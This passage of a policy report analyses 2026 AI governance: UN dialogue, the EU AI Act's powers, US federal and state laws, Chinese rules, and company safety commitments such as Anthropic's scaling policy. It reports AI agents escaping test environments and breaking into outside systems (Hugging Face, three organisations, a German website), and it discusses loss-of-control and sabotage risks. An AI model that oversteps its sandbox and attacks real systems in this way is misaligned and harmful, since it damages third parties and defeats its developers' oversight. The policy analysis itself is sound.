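Between January and the Geneva meeting in July, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the South African news site IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computers, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Any agreement on catastrophic risk would have to deal with this difference in priorities.

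More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The submissions therefore do not fit neatly into a split between poor countries asking for technology and rich ones worried about safety, and many people in poorer regions may share that worry. Still, most UN members are developing countries, and their governments have strong reasons to ask for capacity first.

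One reason is that they depend on technology they do not control. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, according to the UN panel. A single supplier also has at least 80% of the world market for each of several steps in making advanced chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that the US government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks in June 2026. The episode caused alarm even in Europe, which is much better able than most regions to build its own systems.

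Open-weight models offer some protection against such a decision. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep patients' data on its own computers, and no foreign company or government can switch the model off. But the developer cannot stop a terrorist group from using another copy. A rule against releasing the weights of the most capable models would reduce the danger of misuse but increase the hospital's dependence on foreign suppliers. A poor country could reasonably ask why it should give up a useful model to reduce a danger that foreign companies created.

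States with leading AI companies have more reason to want limits, at least on what others can obtain. Their companies may lose valuable secrets, and an enemy could use their models to attack them. They also give up little by restricting access, because their own laboratories would keep the technology. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly disagree about export restrictions, which some see as protection against weapons and others as an obstacle to medicine and industry.

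Poorer states also need safety measures. The UN panel finds them more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to resist and recover from attacks. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed for American users may miss a fraud that relies on East African mobile payments. A government cannot find such faults without people who know how to test a model. Capacity-building would therefore help with safety too if it paid for testers and not only for more computers.

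*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI might offer computing power, tested models and training for inspectors to countries that agreed to restrict the most dangerous releases. It would be harder to enforce because, unlike uranium, models can easily be copied.

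### Whether every state should have a say

Some critics argue that the UN could reinforce the concentration of power it wants to reduce. In a UN transcript, one speaker warned, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". The countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests they accept and which institutions may certify a system as safe. If the UN based common rules on this evidence, the leading companies could shape the tests that they and their smaller rivals must pass.

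The criticism applies particularly to the panel because it reviews existing research and runs no experiments of its own. Its members come from every region and can question that research, but they cannot examine a model that its developer keeps secret. The panel acknowledges the problem and calls for independent testing. Until someone pays for that testing and companies allow it, the UN will depend on evidence from the organisations it wants to oversee.

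The United States objects for a different reason. It signed the Council of Europe treaty in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but the Trump administration has opposed a governing role for the UN. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China.

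China has supported the UN process and also proposed a body of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China suggested basing the organisation in Shanghai. In an action plan published at the same time, the government backed the UN's panel and dialogue and presented the new organisation as an addition to the UN. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

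The offer is attractive to governments that put capacity-building first, partly because Chinese companies already release highly capable open-weight models. It could also give China more influence over technical standards and over the countries that rely on its technology. The organisation's effect on catastrophic risk would depend largely on whether it tested models before helping to spread them. Sharing powerful open-weight models without testing them would make access fairer but would also make misuse easier.

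Smaller groups can move faster. At France's summer 2026 meeting of advanced economies, leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents and made commitments on child safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions. A small group that included every country with a frontier developer could set safety rules for most of today's important models, but the group in France did not include China.

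A forum that includes every state has a different advantage. A ban in some countries does little if a developer can publish the same model from another, and countries that had no part in making a rule have less reason to enforce it. The UN panel describes existing summits and standards bodies as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and considers a permanent UN platform one promising way to continue the discussion.

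Membership alone would not make such a forum effective. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that UN talks may never produce a binding agreement, citing the exemptions in the European treaty. It compares the talks with the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A global AI treaty without the United States would likewise leave out the country with most of the world's AI computing power. Even without a treaty, the UN could help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model and train people to test one.

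## The EU AI Act and national rules in the United States and China

Most binding rules on frontier models are domestic laws. The EU has the strictest, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation, while California and New York have passed their own laws. China's binding rules mainly concern services for the Chinese public. A law in a large market can bind foreign companies that want customers there, so it can partly substitute for an international agreement, but it has much less effect on models that developers publish elsewhere.

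### Which models the EU Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Act presumes such capabilities once a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can contest that presumption.

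In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. South Korea's law and a Chinese safety framework use a reference point of about 10^26, ten times higher, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), an article from a Geneva security policy centre. The lower European figure covers more models, including some well behind the frontier, so the Commission's AI Office may have to spread its attention across many companies that pose little danger.

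The Commission's guidelines prevent developers from avoiding the general-purpose classification by shrinking a large model into a cheaper one. When the Commission decides whether the small model is general-purpose, it counts the compute used for the original.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission while still building a model with systemic risk, even if the model is open-source. The developer must also evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, and report any serious incident to the Commission. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) also lists a duty to protect the model against theft and misuse. These duties are much more specific than anything in the Council of Europe treaty.

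Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it meets the same duties. The code requires signatories to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), they may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Each company first makes this judgement itself, using criteria it has largely written, although the AI Office can question the result.

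The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Commission has sent questions about copyright and security to more than 30 AI developers, several of them Chinese, according to Таралеж's Bulgarian report *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still follow the Act for its public version. The Act does not cover a system that a defence ministry builds for itself, however dangerous it is.

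### What the Commission can now do

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents and information, and require access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such risk across the EU. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's release, or to withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

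A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model or giving misleading information can bring the same fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

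The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the AI Office's strongest powers apply after release unless it has already acted on an early notification.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers came within weeks. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into three organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though this could slip to January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*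 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet found a breach or announced a formal investigation.

The Commission has so far depended heavily on the companies for information. In October it asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which limits what they can report. The replies reached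 Brussels on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, and the agents escaped during tests. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission has a case. However, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their models in closed environments, but the models attacked real servers, and the Act does not make clear whether that counts as real-world testing.

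A Commission official has offered a middle position, in which the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This makes sense as safety policy, because an escaped agent does the same damage to its victim whether or not the model is for sale. It is less secure as a reading of the law, because the exemption depends on when the testing takes place and its wording does not mention tests that go wrong.

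The Commission might avoid that problem by focusing on what the companies did before the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use, and Pistillo notes that the code extends this duty to the whole life of a model, including before release. This argument is stronger for a model that the company later put on the EU market than for an experimental model that never left the laboratory.

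The dispute also matters for models that companies use internally for months. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company "puts into service" an AI system when its own staff in the EU start using it for real work, and that the Act then applies to the model inside it. Testing before that point would remain exempt.

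The Act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo suggests interpreting this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, researchers who train a small model to behave deceptively so that they can study it would be exempt, but a company that uses a powerful model to improve its next product would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is an imperfect test, since the particle physics laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale. He concludes that it remains an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. If the courts decide that it does not, a company could use its most capable model to build the next one without meeting any of the Act's duties, provided it sold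 neither in Europe.

### The United States

In early May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would have required government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the country's approval process for medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The administration was responding to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations.

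The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June is milder. It directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order forbids using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

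Thirty days gives the government time to find and fix some weaknesses in its own networks before others can use the model. But developers can refuse, and the scheme selects models only by their cyber ability. Government scientists test models for biological and chemical dangers under separate agreements, which are also voluntary. Outsiders cannot judge how well the 30-day scheme works, because the White House decided to show the details only to companies that may take part (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

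State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. This threshold is far lower than the millions of deaths in Chin's account of catastrophic risk. The lower threshold is sensible because regulators can also learn from smaller disasters.

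Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, to the state. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. The law expressly covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, which the EU's law covers less clearly.

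New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. According to GCSP, it gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The New York legislature originally defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. Neither state's officials can block a release.

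These state laws may not survive in their present form. The technology industry wants a single national standard, and the Trump administration has tried to remove state rules it considers too burdensome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

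In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and added independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In July the two introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

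Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill. Obernolte has not accepted the new version, which would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump could still veto the bill.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December that heard arguments from both sides. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states must be able to respond to new risks. Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to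 the federal government. The same reasoning applies to risks that cross national borders, but there is no higher government to manage them.

### China

China regulated generative AI earlier than the EU or the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer it to the public in mainland China have had to follow binding rules on training data and content, including a ban on material that threatens state power or national unity. A service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithms with the authorities. The rules do not cover research, or services not offered to the Chinese public.

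A chatbot that passes an assessment of its political answers may still give dangerous advice about a virus. China addresses that kind of risk mostly through guidance, including two frameworks that are not legally binding. One, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, has a special tier for the most advanced systems and covers dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The other, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, calls for testing for extreme risks before release.

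GCSP treats these documents as evidence that the great powers are coming to agree on the dangers, a rough compute threshold and the idea of testing before release. Chinese and American officials now describe the dangers in similar terms. The testing rules differ much more, since testing is compulsory under the EU Act, voluntary under Trump's order and recommended by TC260.

### The same model from three cities

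Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its own tests show that the model could help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous, but the company wants to publish the weights for anyone to download.

If the company is in Paris, it should have notified the Commission while it was still developing the model. It must evaluate and reduce the danger, and if it has signed the code of practice, it must not publish while the risk is unacceptable. The threat of a fine on its worldwide turnover gives it a strong reason to hold back. But if it publishes anyway, the Commission can only order it to take down the file, and copies already downloaded will keep working.

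In San Francisco, the company must publish its safety plan and, before release, a summary of its risk assessment. If the plan rules out releasing such a model, publishing the weights would break state law and could bring a penalty. If the plan sets no such limit, the release may well be legal. The company may show the model to the federal government first, but the NSA's test would not flag a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

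A company in Hangzhou would have to pass China's security assessment before offering the model as a chatbot to the public there. The 2023 rules do not clearly apply if it only posts the weights for users abroad. TC260's guidance would advise it to test for extreme risks. The company would find it hard to refuse an official who told it not to release the model. The Chinese government may therefore have more power to stop the release than its published rules suggest, but foreign governments can't count on it to use that power for their benefit.

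The EU AI Act also applies to companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou if they make a model available in Europe, even free of charge. An American company with large European sales has good reason to comply. A Chinese laboratory without staff, property or customers in the EU could ignore a fine, and the Commission would have no easy way to collect it.

The four would-be weapon makers in the earlier example could download the file from any of the three cities, so the weakest set of rules limits how much protection the other two provide.

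### Whether large markets set the world's standards

Some scholars expect EU law to raise standards well beyond Europe. The lawyer Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that wants access to the EU's large market often finds it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make separate products for each region. This seems plausible for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that checks whether a model can help with biological weapons before selling it in Germany has also checked the model it sells in Brazil, because they are the same model. Better protection against theft also benefits every country.

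The behavior of American companies provides some evidence of this. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report about a German website that its agents had hijacked. A company could not escape these duties by moving its headquarters, because they depend on where it offers the model.

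A company can avoid the AI Act's obligations by keeping a product out of Europe. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, EU institutions were among those left without it. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A Commission spokesperson said that powers taking effect in August would secure access to Mythos if it was needed. Anthropic had not withheld the model to escape the Act, so the case is poor evidence that regulation drives products away, but it shows how little the EU can do about a model that its developer chooses not to offer there.

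A safety law can be meant to keep dangerous models off the market, and Virkkunen has said that a system should not be on the market if its own company calls it very dangerous. But withholding a model like Mythos can deny Europeans its benefits without removing the risk. The organisations in Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the programme's first month, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, and Anthropic's representative expected competitors to have models with similar abilities within months. A hospital in Lisbon that could not use such a model to find its own weaknesses would still be exposed to attackers who had one.

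Politics may weaken the EU's influence further. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI could increase the tension. The Commission therefore has to weigh a fine against the risk of American retaliation, and the June cut-off of Anthropic's models showed that Washington can deny Europe access. The Commission has the most influence over companies that earn a lot of money in Europe and expect to keep doing so, and much less over a developer that gives its model away and has no European revenue to lose.

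## Safety promises by AI companies

The companies that build frontier models have made promises about catastrophic risk. The broadest are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which firms from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The firms promised not to build or release a model whose dangers they could not contain. But each firm sets its own limit on danger and judges whether its model has reached it. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest in a comparison of twelve, no longer promises to stop if its rivals carry on.

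### What the companies promised in Seoul

Under the commitments, a company sets thresholds at which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless they were reduced. It tests its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. It also explains which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds. If no safeguards can do so, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text. Neither the Council of Europe treaty nor California's law contains such a duty.

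The companies decide almost everything else. They should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but those governments do not have to approve the thresholds. A threshold can refer to a model's abilities, an estimate of risk or the strength of the safeguards, so companies' limits are hard to compare. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. No inspector checks whether they keep their promises, and there is no penalty for a company that breaks them.

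Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

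METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted four more signatories by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, although the first sixteen had promised to do so by a summit in France in February 2025. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). All four companies have released open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once others have downloaded them, so the commitments are weakest for the models that are hardest to control after release.

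### How a threshold becomes a decision

A safety framework is supposed to require that, if a model reaches a certain ability, the company has certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four such thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for. The fourth concerns the automation of research, for now mainly research on AI. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached the fourth.

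Under the policy, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the normal rate of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean achieving two normal years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain.

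Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a risk report that covers each danger, the safeguards against it and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, of one assessment. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, usually learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

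*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the research threshold through this process. In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

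On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. This counts in its favour, since it could have argued about the missing 0.03 for months. However, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company must work towards recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats from employees or the AI systems themselves. It must also pursue ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. If the public version of a risk report leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment. These measures are useful, but a reader of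 the Seoul commitments might have expected a stronger response at a threshold for catastrophic risk.

### How well companies keep their word

The best evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an earlier set, made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights against theft was only 17%. Some companies may do more about security than they disclose, since a detailed description could help a thief, but then the public cannot tell whether they have kept the promise.

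Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the French nonprofit SaferAI, examined the twelve published safety frameworks. They scored each from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, a Canadian company, 8%. The median was 18%. Companies often wrote only that they "may consider" a step such as a pause. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to a demanding standard.

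These scores measure what the frameworks contain, and a company may do better or worse in practice. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study gives one clear case of a broken promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. An earlier draft of that framework had contained specific limits on cyber abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those limits in July 2025, and xAI left them out of the final version, published the next month.

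Anthropic has kept at least one promise early. It had set a deadline of January 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, based on Anthropic's own assessment of how the system compared with several months of paid searches.

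California's law gives some promises legal force by penalising large developers that break their own published plans. The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, which the state would presumably enforce instead of the company's scaling policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin calls the compliance document weaker and objects that it has no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models.

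### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

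In its new policy, Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but every company can use it. Stelling and colleagues found that several firms already measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The Seoul promise not to build a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments require when a company changes its approach, but the change is hard to reconcile with that promise.

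Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. First, if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

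Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore rarely be sure of a long lead. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless or keeps its safeguards secret. The policy thus leaves Anthropic to decide whether to pause in a close race between several companies, which is when a pause would be most valuable. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

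### Mythos Preview and the outside evaluators

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its best model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first, giving up an opportunity to sell it widely. Mowshowitz accepts that this decision and others listed by Amodei cost the company a substantial amount, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

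This is the best evidence that a company will accept a loss to prevent misuse. It is weaker evidence for written promises because none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers cyberattacks. The company's leaders made a good decision that the policy did not require, and other leaders could have decided differently.

Outside evaluators may make such decisions easier to check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each with its own scope.

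These evaluators lack the legal powers of a bank examiner, so they can publish a warning but cannot stop a model. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Both companies invited the evaluators in, and no law would prevent them from ending the arrangement.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests what to expect. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and thought the company's public report had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for such work, although it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. Its readiness to disagree is encouraging,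 but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, which governments would need to judge how much time they have.

### Why some in the industry want laws

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026) supported their case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

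Amodei followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its release, internal use or training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and models above certain levels of ability would need safeguards to match those levels, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The US government's current testing scheme is voluntary for American developers.

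Anthropic has started on some of this alone. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, Mathur reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though other accounts of the essay mention only the training delay. The company now waits 14 days before letting a new model work on the abilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much delay a company thinks it can accept on its own.

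Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is among the leaders in the race and could afford tests and licences that might ruin a smaller rival. According to Mowshowitz, the company had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's November essay opposes broad federal limits on state laws.

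The plan would also let a regulator block Anthropic's own models and slow the AI-assisted research its business depends on, so it seems poorly suited to gaining the company an advantage. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having someone other than the leading companies write the tests. Like Sacks, Karpf distrusts Amodei, but Karpf concludes that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, whereas Amodei considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable.

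### What open-weight models do to a promise

A company's control over a model on its own computers protects the public only until someone publishes a similarly capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

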